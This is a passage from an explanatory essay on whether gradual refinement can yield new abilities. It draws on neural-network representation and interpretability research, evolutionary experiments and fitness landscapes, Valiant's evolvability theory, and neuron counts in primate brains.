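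Changing one weight at a time showed an equally sharp contrast between the two networks. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth, another made the skull wink, and most changes left the skull recognisable. In the SGD network, changing a single weight just distorted the picture.

They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. The network is *fractured* when it stores one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several disconnected places, and *entangled* when features that should be independent interfere with each other, so that adjusting the mouth also bends the forehead. The first fault is like copied-and-pasted code, and the second is like functions that overwrite each other's variables. A network like this can produce the correct output for everything in its training data and still be a poor starting point for learning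 anything new.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so the skull inherited its symmetry. SGD optimized directly for the finished image, and nothing made it find symmetry first. They suspect that the fixed target may matter more than the choice between SGD and evolution. When earlier researchers used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which may be a sign of the same disorder.

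The contrast also appears in two other Picbreeder images, and it persists when the researchers look for order along combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. But there are two reasons to doubt that it holds for all training towards an objective.

The skull network had only a single image to learn. It could get every pixel right without representing the fact that skulls are symmetrical, so learning that fact would have helped it little. Learning how to add would help a language model more if, as Gwern argued, its text contains too many sums to memorise.

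Picbreeder also favoured tidy networks in a way that SGD did not. A visitor could continue a line only if the mutated offspring included something worth choosing. Images whose mutations were mostly not worth choosing would tend to die out, while those that produced winking or grinning skulls would tend to be continued. The process had no target image, but over generations it probably selected for networks whose output changed sensibly when their weights changed. A fairer comparison would be with a network that SGD had also trained to change in this way.

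### Does the same happen in language models?

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that this extends to large models. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but each time it gave ten instead of nine for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. If it had a single procedure for adding, the kind of object should not have mattered. Similarly, a 2025 image generator from OpenAI could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one.

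GPT-4 adds up the birds correctly. The model might now have one procedure for addition, or it might have more fragments that cover more cases. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. But if failures count as signs of fracture, and successes might mean that the fracture has become harder to see, behaviour alone can't test the hypothesis very well. A proper test requires looking inside large models.

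Some of that evidence supports them. They cite research on a network that learned to track the board in Othello using many local rules, each for a particular arrangement of pieces. They also cite research on Anthropic's model Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule of thumb for the rough size of the answer.

Results from autumn 2026 mostly point the other way. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for tangled networks. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to have several unrelated jobs, such as one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, counting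 a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Much of what looked like arbitrary mixing came from neurons expanding to detect related things, as when one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements from a related model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in its expert modules (the parts the model turns on selectively for each token), and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish random text from passages that made the neuron fire with 95% accuracy. They still found some neurons that have several unrelated roles.

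*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

The most direct evidence on whether training objectives make neurons hard to interpret comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. When Cammarata and others first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. If this result holds up, gradient training towards a conventional objective can produce neurons that are fairly easy to interpret, and some of the earlier difficulty came from design faults that refinement has since fixed.

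inneratom-ai (2026) disagrees in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In every family of dense models (those without expert modules), larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts don't test the 90% estimate, and a larger model might use more neurons because it stores more knowledge.

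In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found that adding one learned list of numbers to a model's internal state could steer it towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly the list was added. This looks like entanglement in the state that carries results between layers, rather than in single neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects information to be compressed and overlapping in that shared state, but not in the neurons.

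The neuron findings also bear on only half of the hypothesis, because a neuron with one clear function is good evidence against entanglement but not against fracture. A model could have separate neurons for counting bricks, apples and geese. Each neuron would get a perfect score in an audit, but the model would still have no general concept of counting.

The evidence on fracture is thinner and more mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models recall facts by several paths. This is a kind of duplication, although the neurons are readable and generally represent related concepts. But they also found that a model reused one neuron to add the name "John" in two unrelated cases, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part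 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that later training reuses the functions of neurons from pretraining. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject, but these could be one mechanism or several copies of it.

A better test would start from one of these groups. Researchers could switch off the neurons that a model uses to count bricks. If the model then lost the ability to count apples and geese but little else, that would be good evidence of a single mechanism for counting. If it could still count geese, it would have the kind of fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe.

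### Text prediction as a broad objective

Defenders of gradient training also reply that Lehman and Stanley's argument is about scores that measure closeness to a distant goal, but nobody trains a language model by measuring how close it is to general intelligence. The loss measures how well the model predicts the next token in a wide variety of text. Learning to spell, add, follow a plot or recognise a legal argument can lower the loss immediately, whether or not the skill resembles anything the model learns later.

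In the maze, this would be like scattering thousands of goals along the corridors, many of them near the start. A robot that learned to reach the nearby goals would have learned to follow walls and turn corners, which would help it reach more distant ones. The search would still have an objective, but the robot could reach many goals by leaving the dead end.

This reply seems largely right about pretraining, and Kumar and colleagues take a version of it seriously. They ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. At some point it might become easier to represent symmetry once than to repeat it for every skull, and the network might reorganise itself, perhaps as in grokking. Or it might keep adding fragments while its loss continued to fall. Kumar and colleagues leave the experiment for future work.

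They also worry that language models train on everything at once, whereas children learn arithmetic before calculus. A model needs some arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic in general, so it may develop separate shortcuts for each. The staircase experiments partly address this worry, because those networks also received the whole task at once and still learned its terms in order. But a staircase task can be learned by only one route, while real text may offer shortcuts at every level.

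Breadth doesn't remove deception altogether, because the loss is still a single average. Suppose a model could merge its three ways of counting into one, but would count worse during the merge. SGD would work against the change unless the loss could fall in some other direction. Unlike novelty search, SGD also keeps no archive of promising alternatives.

The reply is weakest for later stages of training that reward a model for completing tasks. If only complete success counts, the signal may vanish, as it does for parity. Designers can add partial credit, but they have to guess which intermediate results lead to success, and a wrong guess recreates the dead end beside the goal. Guessing is hardest for tasks that nobody has done before, because there is no record of the steps.

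## What step-by-step change has produced in evolution

Natural selection proceeds by small steps, without a designer to work out which intermediate results deserve credit. Offspring differ from their parents by a few mutations, and the variants that leave more descendants become common. DNA and its nearly universal code have stayed much the same for billions of years, yet life that was once all single-celled now includes animals that see, fly and think. People who expect refinement to be enough often cite evolution as an existence proof that local search can produce new kinds of ability.

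The evolution of the eye refutes the claim that small steps only ever give better versions of the same thing. A patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal distinguish light from dark. If the patch sinks into a cup, the animal can also detect where the light comes from. If the opening of the cup narrows, a blurred image forms, and a lens then sharpens it. Living animals have eyes of all these kinds, and each kind is useful. This example doesn't show how often such a path exists, or what happens when there isn't one.

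### Wright's valleys

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the search landscape to biology in 1932. Each position is a genotype, and its height is fitness, or expected reproductive success. Wright feared that real landscapes might have an astronomical number of peaks, most of them low, and that populations would get trapped on them, as Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues recount in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023).

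In a large population, a harmful mutation almost never spreads to everyone. But a few carriers may survive long enough for one of their descendants to acquire a second mutation that makes up for the first. Suppose a bacterium needs two mutations to gain some benefit, and the first alone lowers its fitness by 1%. For the gut bacterium *E. coli*, Papkou and colleagues use a mutation rate of 2.2 × 10^(−10) per position per generation and a population of about 100 million. The average number of carriers alive at any time is then

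population × mutation rate ÷ cost = 10^8 × 2.2 × 10^(−10) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 2

Each carrier has the same tiny chance of getting the second mutation, so the wait is about two billion generations. At 2,000 generations a year, that is a million years. With two harmful steps instead of one, the wait becomes about 45 million times longer, or some 10,000 times the age of the Earth. A population can therefore eventually cross a fitness valley with one harmful step, but crossing one with two is practically impossible unless the population is far larger or there is a way around the valley.

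Chance is one way a population can leave a local peak. In a small population, a mildly harmful mutation can spread because its few carriers happen to leave more offspring, and Wright hoped that species divided into small groups would explore the fitness landscape this way. The evidence for this is limited. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* examined eight measured landscapes and found that larger populations mostly reached higher fitness, although an intermediate size did best on two of the landscapes. Mutations that make no difference to fitness are probably more helpful, since they can spread by chance in a population of any size and let it wander across level ground until an upward step is within reach.

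A part that evolved for one job can turn out to suit another. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm, or helped them display, before any of them flew. A change in the environment can also make a once harmful evolutionary step beneficial. Parasites continually change their hosts' environment, and *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports that evolving alongside parasites led digital organisms to evolve more complex traits.

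Michael Conrad, a theoretical biologist, argued that many apparent peaks disappear when more genes can vary. A genotype that looks isolated when only two or three genes can vary may lie on a ridge once others can vary too, for the same reason that saddle points are common in large networks. Gene duplication adds new directions to the landscape because a spare copy of a gene can change while the original keeps working, much as an extra neuron turned some false minima into saddles.

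### Programs that evolved logic

Fossils seldom record every step towards a complex feature. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues avoided this problem by studying evolution in Avida, a software world in which short programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processor time. The ancestor could only copy itself. A program that performed a logic function on two 32-bit strings got more processor time and so reproduced faster.

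The experiment rewarded nine functions. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two strings match. The only logic instruction available was NAND ("not and"), and EQU needs at least five NAND operations, coordinated with many other instructions. Performing a function multiplied a program's processor time by 2^n, where n was the minimum number of NAND operations required, so the simplest functions doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then varied which of the simpler functions were rewarded.

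| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it even though they tried more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million for the populations also rewarded for simpler functions. With 50 populations, the experiment could have missed a success rate of a few percent, but the difference between 0 and 23 successes is far too large to be luck.

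Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever had that genotype. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program that could do EQU, the new ability disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary on that route.

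The mutation just before EQU was harmful in only five of the 23 successful populations, and EQU depended on that mutation in three of those five, so crossing a fitness valley at the last step was unusual. Reusing instructions from simpler functions was much more common. In the lineage traced in the study, EQU needed 35 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. A single mutation could complete EQU only because almost everything else it needed was already in place.

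Some readers may object that the experimenters biased the result by rewarding simpler functions that happened to be useful for the harder one. Lenski and colleagues reply that "that is precisely what evolutionary theory requires". This is a fair answer if the question is whether selection can build complex things, but it leaves open how often rewards in nature are graded as neatly as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

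The middle row of the table is the more interesting result for anyone designing a training objective. EQU evolved in all 36 environments that withheld the rewards for one or two simpler functions, so no single simpler function was indispensable. The experimenters had to reward many simpler functions, but they did not need to know in advance which ones would lead to EQU. Sometimes an ability evolves without being rewarded directly. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes a population of digital organisms that evolved a way to count its steps, an ability only indirectly connected with its fitness.

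### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain, and researchers have kept them growing ever since. The bacteria feed on a small amount of glucose. The liquid they grow in also contains about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule, but *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present.

For a long time the populations improved without changing in kind. After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, and two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review, notes that all of the populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations, though a biologist might once have expected them to reach their best possible fitness after a few thousand.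 Eleven of the twelve improved steadily without gaining a qualitatively new capability, as a critic of refinement would predict.

In the twelfth *E. coli* population, a variant that could feed weakly on citrate evolved shortly before generation 31,500. By about generation 33,000, its descendants were using citrate well, and the population had grown several-fold. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traced the ability to a duplicated stretch of DNA. *E. coli* already had a gene for a citrate transporter, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. The duplication put a copy of the gene next to a switch that oxygen doesn't turn off.

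Zachary Blount, who had reported the main result with colleagues in 2008, wanted to know why citrate use took so long to evolve. The mutation might have been extremely rare, or it might have depended on earlier mutations. Frozen samples from the population's whole history let him restart evolution from different points. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, although still very rarely, so earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

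The benefit of citrate use did not grow steadily as those mutations accumulated. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) put the crucial genetic change into older strains. The change raised fitness by about 2% in the strain where it had evolved and by about 1% in the original ancestor. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains from the years between, and in five of them it cut fitness by more than 20%.

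They argue that the citrate mutation was already beneficial in the ancestor, but its carriers lost out to competitors with mutations that improved growth on glucose by more. Some of those mutations then made the citrate mutation harmful. A weak citrate user could survive long enough to improve only after further mutations had reversed this effect and progress on glucose had slowed. They call such histories "short-sighted evolutionary trajectories". The 1% advantage in the ancestor is close to the smallest difference their method can detect, so that part is less certain than the rest. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* adds that one of the earlier mutations, itself useful for growth on acetate, helped save the rudimentary ability from extinction.

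This is a good biological parallel to the fear that a field will keep improving its best method and overlook a weaker one that leads further. It also shows that a population can escape such a trap without any change of method. Nobody altered the experiment, and the population that escaped did so through the same mutation and selection that had created the trap.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) contest the importance that Lenski's group gives to historical accident. Their group obtained citrate users much sooner by selecting for them directly. The two results are compatible, because the same mutation, if it gives a cell a slight ability to eat citrate, can help a lot when the cell is starving but hardly at all when it is competing for glucose.

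### Landscapes that biologists have measured

Until recently, arguments about valleys relied mostly on theory. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, measured a small landscape completely. They took five mutations in a gene that protects bacteria from antibiotics, built all 32 combinations and tested each against the drug cefotaxime. Bacteria with all five withstood about 47,000 times the dose that stopped the starting strain. (Their abstract gives a rounder figure of 100,000.)

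Five mutations can occur in 5! = 120 orders. In 102 of these, at least one step brings no benefit, so selection would not favor every step. Weinreich and colleagues estimate that populations would follow one of just two to four of the remaining 18 orders in half of all cases.

The order matters because mutations change each other's effects. One of the five, G238S, makes the protective enzyme better at destroying the drug but less stable. Another, M182T, makes the enzyme more stable. This mutation gives the starting strain no measurable benefit, but raises resistance about 23-fold in a strain that already has G238S.

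Although 85% of the direct routes are closed, a population can't get trapped, because the landscape has only one peak and from each of the other 31 combinations at least one single change increases resistance. People often cite this paper to show how constrained evolution is, but a search needs only one open route. Open routes can also be indirect. Depristo, Hartl and Weinreich (2007), in *Mutational reversions during adaptive protein evolution*, found many routes on which selection favours a mutation, then its removal, and later its return.

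Papkou and colleagues studied a much larger landscape, which does have traps. They made all 262,144 (4^9) possible variants of nine DNA letters in an *E. coli* gene, grew the bacteria in the antibiotic trimethoprim, and measured the fitness of 99.7% of the variants. The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as a completely random landscape of comparable size. Of these, 408 had lower fitness than the normal gene, and only 74 had high fitness. If populations ended on peaks at random, 14% would reach a high one.

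In a million simulated climbs from random starting points, 76.5% reached a high fitness peak. The median high peak can be reached from 69% of all variants by steps that each increase fitness, whereas the median low peak can be reached from only 28 variants. The climbs to high peaks were also short, averaging 5.6 steps. A second simulation, which followed whole populations with realistic mutation rates, had almost the same success rate, 73.1%.

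The number of peaks is a poor guide to how likely a search is to get stuck. A low peak with only 28 variants around it traps almost no searches, whereas Wright assumed that many low peaks would trap most of them. Detours through extra dimensions, which Conrad had emphasised, played no major role here because the direct routes were usually open.

Part of the reason is specific to this gene. Nearly every working variant has one of two chemically similar amino acids at one position. The two have similar DNA codes, so most climbs begin by acquiring one of them and then have many ways to continue. Papkou and colleagues acknowledge that three amino acids in one gene are a tiny sample and that other landscapes might be harder to climb. The theoretical ecologist James O'Dwyer notes in Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) that nothing guaranteed such wide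 slopes.

These two experiments also began with a gene that already worked. By contrast, Hayashi, Aita and colleagues (2006), in *Experimental Rugged Fitness Landscape in Protein Sequence Space*, replaced part of a virus's coat protein, which it needs for infection, with a random chain of 139 amino acids. After 20 rounds of mutation and selection, the virus was 17,000 times more infectious, so step-by-step improvement was possible even from a random start. The gain is less impressive than it sounds, though, because a badly defective virus has a lot of room to improve.

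### A theory of what can evolve

Measured landscapes are small, and no experiment could map one for a whole animal. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant instead asked which mechanisms natural selection can produce in realistic populations.

In his model, x is a situation an organism may face, f(x) is the best response, and r(x) is the organism's actual response. Responses are +1 or −1. Performance is the average agreement between the two:

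Perf(r) = average of f(x) × r(x)

An organism's score is the fraction of its responses that are correct minus the fraction that are wrong. One that is always right scores 1, one that guesses scores about 0, and one that is right 75% of the time scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In each generation, a limited number of mutants face a limited number of situations. Selection keeps a mutant that does clearly better or, if there is none, one that does about as well. A class of functions is *evolvable* if this process can get as close as we like to a score of 1, whichever function in the class defines the correct responses, while the population size, the number of generations and the number of situations per generation grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

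In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that this is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning, which *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) describes. The learner can only choose a function φ, with values between −1 and 1, and receive the approximate average of φ(x) × f(x), without ever seeing individual examples. These requests are called correlational statistical queries.

One half of the equivalence is that a learner with such queries can imitate evolution, because a mutant's performance is an average of this form, with r in place of φ. For the other half, Feldman designed organisms whose mutations act as queries. A mutation mixes a little of φ into the organism's behaviour and spreads only if φ correlates well enough with f, so the surviving genome contains the answer to the query.

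The result bears on gradient training too. Write N for the network's output, y for the correct answer and w for one parameter. The slope of the average of (N − y)²/2 is

average of N × (slope of N) − average of y × (slope of N)

where "slope of N" means how fast the output changes with w. The correct answers appear only in the second term, which is a correlation. Gradient descent on the full average therefore gets the same kind of information as evolution and shares its blindness to parity. It gets far more of it, however, because each step supplies one such number for every parameter, while an organism's reproductive success says only how well all its genes did together. (Training on single examples can in principle extract more than correlations, as Abbe and Sandon's construction showed.)

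Step-by-step change can have severe limits. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, reports that even linear separators are not weakly evolvable if a method has to cope with every possible distribution of situations. A linear separator compares a weighted vote with a threshold, which is about as much as one artificial neuron computes. This is a worst-case result, and conditions in nature may well be easier.

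What can evolve also depends on how responses are scored. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) explains that organisms with graded responses, penalized by the square of their error, can evolve more than organisms whose responses are simply right or wrong. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* proves that a slowly moving target doesn't reduce what can evolve in Valiant's sense. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) found hardly any earlier experiments on whether the classes that are evolvable in theory evolve in simulation.

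### Poor layouts and unchanged lineages

Biologists often cite the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box, as evidence that evolution does get stuck. On the left side, the nerve runs down into the chest, passes under the main artery from the heart and comes back up the neck, a detour of several metres in a giraffe. In the fish-like ancestors of mammals, the corresponding nerve passed behind an artery on a fairly direct route to the gills. As necks grew longer, the nerve could lengthen through a series of small changes, but moving it to the other side of the artery would have required a large rearrangement of the embryo.

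In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. In an octopus, the fibres run behind these cells, so there is no blind spot. Some biologists think the vertebrate layout has compensating benefits, such as a better blood supply to the light-sensitive cells. No sequence of working eyes seems to lead from one layout to the other.

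These look like real local optima, but each limits only one feature, which critics of refinement tend to overlook. A design can be stuck in one feature for hundreds of millions of years while it gains new abilities through others. Eagles see superbly with the same back-to-front retina, and humans evolved speech despite the nerve's detour. To show that a technique is at a dead end, one has to find a flaw that refinement can't repair and that blocks the ability in question.

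A more serious difficulty is that some lineages never changed in kind. Bacteria have existed for most of the roughly four billion years since life began, in vastly greater numbers than animals, and they are still mostly single cells. The complex cells from which all animals and plants descend arose when one microbe took in another, whose descendants became the mitochondria that supply those cells with energy. As far as anyone knows, this happened once. Whether it counts as refinement depends on the definition. Selection on DNA continued as before, but merging two lineages that had been separate for perhaps a billion years was a large step.

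Selection favors reproduction, and bacteria reproduce extremely well as they are, so remaining bacteria is not a failure. Their history shows that long improvement need not lead to new kinds of ability, but it isn't evidence that step-by-step change could not have made them more complex.

### Time, targets and winners

AI companies don't have evolution's billions of years or astronomical numbers of organisms, but this is a weaker objection to the existence proof than it looks. Gradient descent gets far more information from each step than selection does. In Avida, populations of 3,600 programs were enough to evolve EQU when simpler functions were rewarded, and extra attempts didn't produce it when they weren't. Time and numbers help a search cross narrow valleys and explore level ground, but the earlier calculation shows how quickly they become insufficient as a valley widens.

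A better objection is that evolution has no fixed target. We picked out eyes and flight as achievements afterwards, from everything that happened to evolve. They don't show that an undirected process can reach a goal chosen in advance, and the question of whether deep learning will lead to AGI is about such a goal. If a laboratory needs one particular ability, the citrate experiment, in which one of twelve populations succeeded, may be a better guide than the whole history of life.

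We also see mostly the lineages in which evolution succeeded. Any species that wonders how minds evolve must belong to a lineage in which one did, whether that happens on nearly every living planet or on one in a trillion. Our existence therefore shows that the path is possible, but it is almost no evidence of how likely a search is to find it. A similar bias may affect which fitness landscapes we see. *How far can you go?*, a review of protein evolution, argues that natural landscapes can't be too rugged or evolution would be impossible. If so, the proteins that biologists study come from landscapes smooth enough to climb, and the landscape of a new engineering problem may not be.

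Abilities that evolved more than once partly avoid this bias, because they can't have depended on a single stroke of luck. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and eyes with lenses evolved independently in vertebrates and octopuses. Bacteria and archaea, two very different groups of microbes, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming, as the essay *Evolution* points out. Human language and technology have no such second case. The laboratory experiments avoid the bias altogether, because the researchers counted the populations that failed.

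Evolution also has to be compared with the right search process in AI. A genome helps to build an animal's body and brain, and the brain then learns what the animal knows. Evolution changed the brain's layout as well as the settings within it, so it resembles researchers' search for better designs at least as much as it resembles the training of one fixed network. Its record is fairly strong evidence that a long series of modest changes to a design can lead to new kinds of ability. It offers much less support for the narrower claim that training today's architecture for longer will do so, because the animals that began to see and fly were no longer built like their ancestors.

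## Whether the human brain is an enlarged primate brain

Evolution may have produced the human brain largely by enlarging a design that other primates already had. If so, enlargement led to language and mathematics in one line of apes, which would be a biological precedent for the scaling hypothesis. This argument requires both that the human brain is built like an enlarged primate brain and that its size explains most of what people can do. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

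### Counting neurons

For years, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that none of the senior neuroscientists in an informal survey could name a source for this figure. Her laboratory had developed a new counting method, in which researchers break preserved brain tissue down into a liquid full of loose cell nuclei, count the nuclei in a small sample, and calculate the total from that. She outlines the method in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview by MIRI, an AI safety institute.

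She found that within a group of related species, brain mass follows a power law:

brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)^k

The exponent k is about 1.55 for rodents and 1.06 for primates. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain is 35 times heavier but a primate brain is only 11 times heavier, because neurons get larger in bigger rodent brains and stay about the same size in bigger primate brains.

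With this rule, a single monkey is enough for a rough prediction of the human number. A capuchin's brain weighs 52 grams and has 3.7 billion neurons. For a primate brain of 1,500 grams, about the human size, the rule gives

3.7 billion × (1,500 ÷ 52)^(1/1.056) ≈ 89 billion

Herculano-Houzel's own predictions come from a fit to several species, leaving humans out.

| Neurons in | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (counted) |
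|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The total number of neurons in the human brain is within 8% of the prediction for a primate and about seven times the prediction for a rodent. The match is looser for individual parts of the brain. The cortex has about a third fewer neurons than predicted, which fits the rule poorly but fits even worse with the old idea that humans owe their intelligence to an overdeveloped cortex.

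The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of only four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that so small a sample narrows the average only to between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five women, whose brains were lighter, found an average of 67 billion. For brains of that weight, the primate rule predicts about 81 billion, which is a fifth too high, while the rodent rule is still wrong by a factor of six. The human brain is therefore roughly what we would expect of a very large primate brain, although the close match between the predicted 93 billion and the measured 86 billion is probably partly luck.

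In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel applies the rule to extinct relatives, whose brain sizes we know from skulls. It gives 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its close relatives, about the same as for a chimpanzee, 50 to 60 billion for early species of *Homo*, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals, which is within the modern range. These estimates assume that the rule holds, so they can't be evidence for it. She suggests that food was the main constraint. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs about 516, and cooking may have made it possible to get that much. If the estimates are right, this looks very much like one design that grew whenever there was enough food to support it.

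### Does the number explain the ability?

An elephant has more neurons than a person. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion in an African elephant, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. If the number of neurons explains human intelligence, it must be mainly the number in the cortex, where the elephant has at most about 6 billion.

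Whales may be a harder case because some estimates give them more cortical neurons than the 16 billion in humans. If those estimates were right, a large number of cortical neurons would not be enough for human abilities. But the nucleus-counting method predicts that whales have no more than a few billion. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, set out to resolve this conflict.

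*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes the evidence that neuron counts drive intelligence as ambiguous, even among primates. Studies of guppies bred for different brain sizes support the idea, but a study of laboratory mice does not.

Herculano-Houzel expects ability to rise much faster than the number of neurons, perhaps with thresholds, because neurons work in combination. If so, a change in quantity could produce what looks like a change in kind. This is a conjecture, and nobody has measured how ability changes with the number of neurons.

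### One circuit, many copies

Enlargement is a better precedent for scaling if the extra tissue is more of the same. The neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, looks fairly uniform, and many neuroscientists have proposed that it repeats one "canonical microcircuit". *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* describes a version based on cat visual cortex. Signals arrive in layer 4 and pass to layers 2 and 3, which exchange signals with layer 5. Layer 5 then sends signals to layer 6 and to regions below the cortex. If the same circuit handled sight, speech and planning, a larger sheet would just have more copies of it.

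*The fractal brain* accepts that such a circuit seems to repeat all over the cortex, and *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* finds enormous support for it in the similarities between areas. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* disagrees, reporting that recent work has not confirmed early findings that the cortex is uniform. One early finding was that about 147,000 neurons lie beneath each square millimetre of cortical surface in a range of mammals, but Herculano-Houzel's counts vary at least threefold among primates alone. *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit* adds that the standard six-layer scheme does not fit a considerable number of areas.

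Some of this variation does not weaken the argument. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* explains a thicker layer as the same circuit handling a heavier load, just as two layers of an artificial network can have the same design but different widths. But it applies the theory only to sensory cortex, because there is evidence that frontal cortex computes differently. This exclusion matters a lot because frontal cortex does much of the planning and reasoning that the argument is about.

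Enlarging a brain also changes how it is organized, even if evolution reused most of the design. In primates, the number of cortical neurons with long-range fibres rises only as the total number of cortical neurons to the power of 0.841, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons has about seven times as many with long-range fibres. Larger brains also have a greater number of distinct areas. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the number at 10 to 15 in small-brained mammals and close to 200 in humans.

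### What changed besides size

Some genes that affect the growth of the cortex exist only in humans. One of them, *ARHGAP11B*, arose when part of an older gene was copied after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. When researchers gave it to embryonic mice and marmosets, the animals produced more of the cells that make neurons. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that extra copies of another stretch of DNA drove brain growth in monkeys, apes and humans.

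*A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation may have contributed to the large human brain by prolonging growth before birth. It cites experiments with lab-grown brain tissue in which one phase of division took 17.5 hours in neuron-producing cells from humans and 12.8 hours in those from chimpanzees.

Critics of the view that the human brain is only a bigger primate brain cite findings like these, but most of these findings explain how the brain got bigger. The gene *SRGAP2C*, which is also unique to humans, supports their case better. It makes connections between neurons mature more slowly and become denser, which changes the brain's wiring as well as its size.

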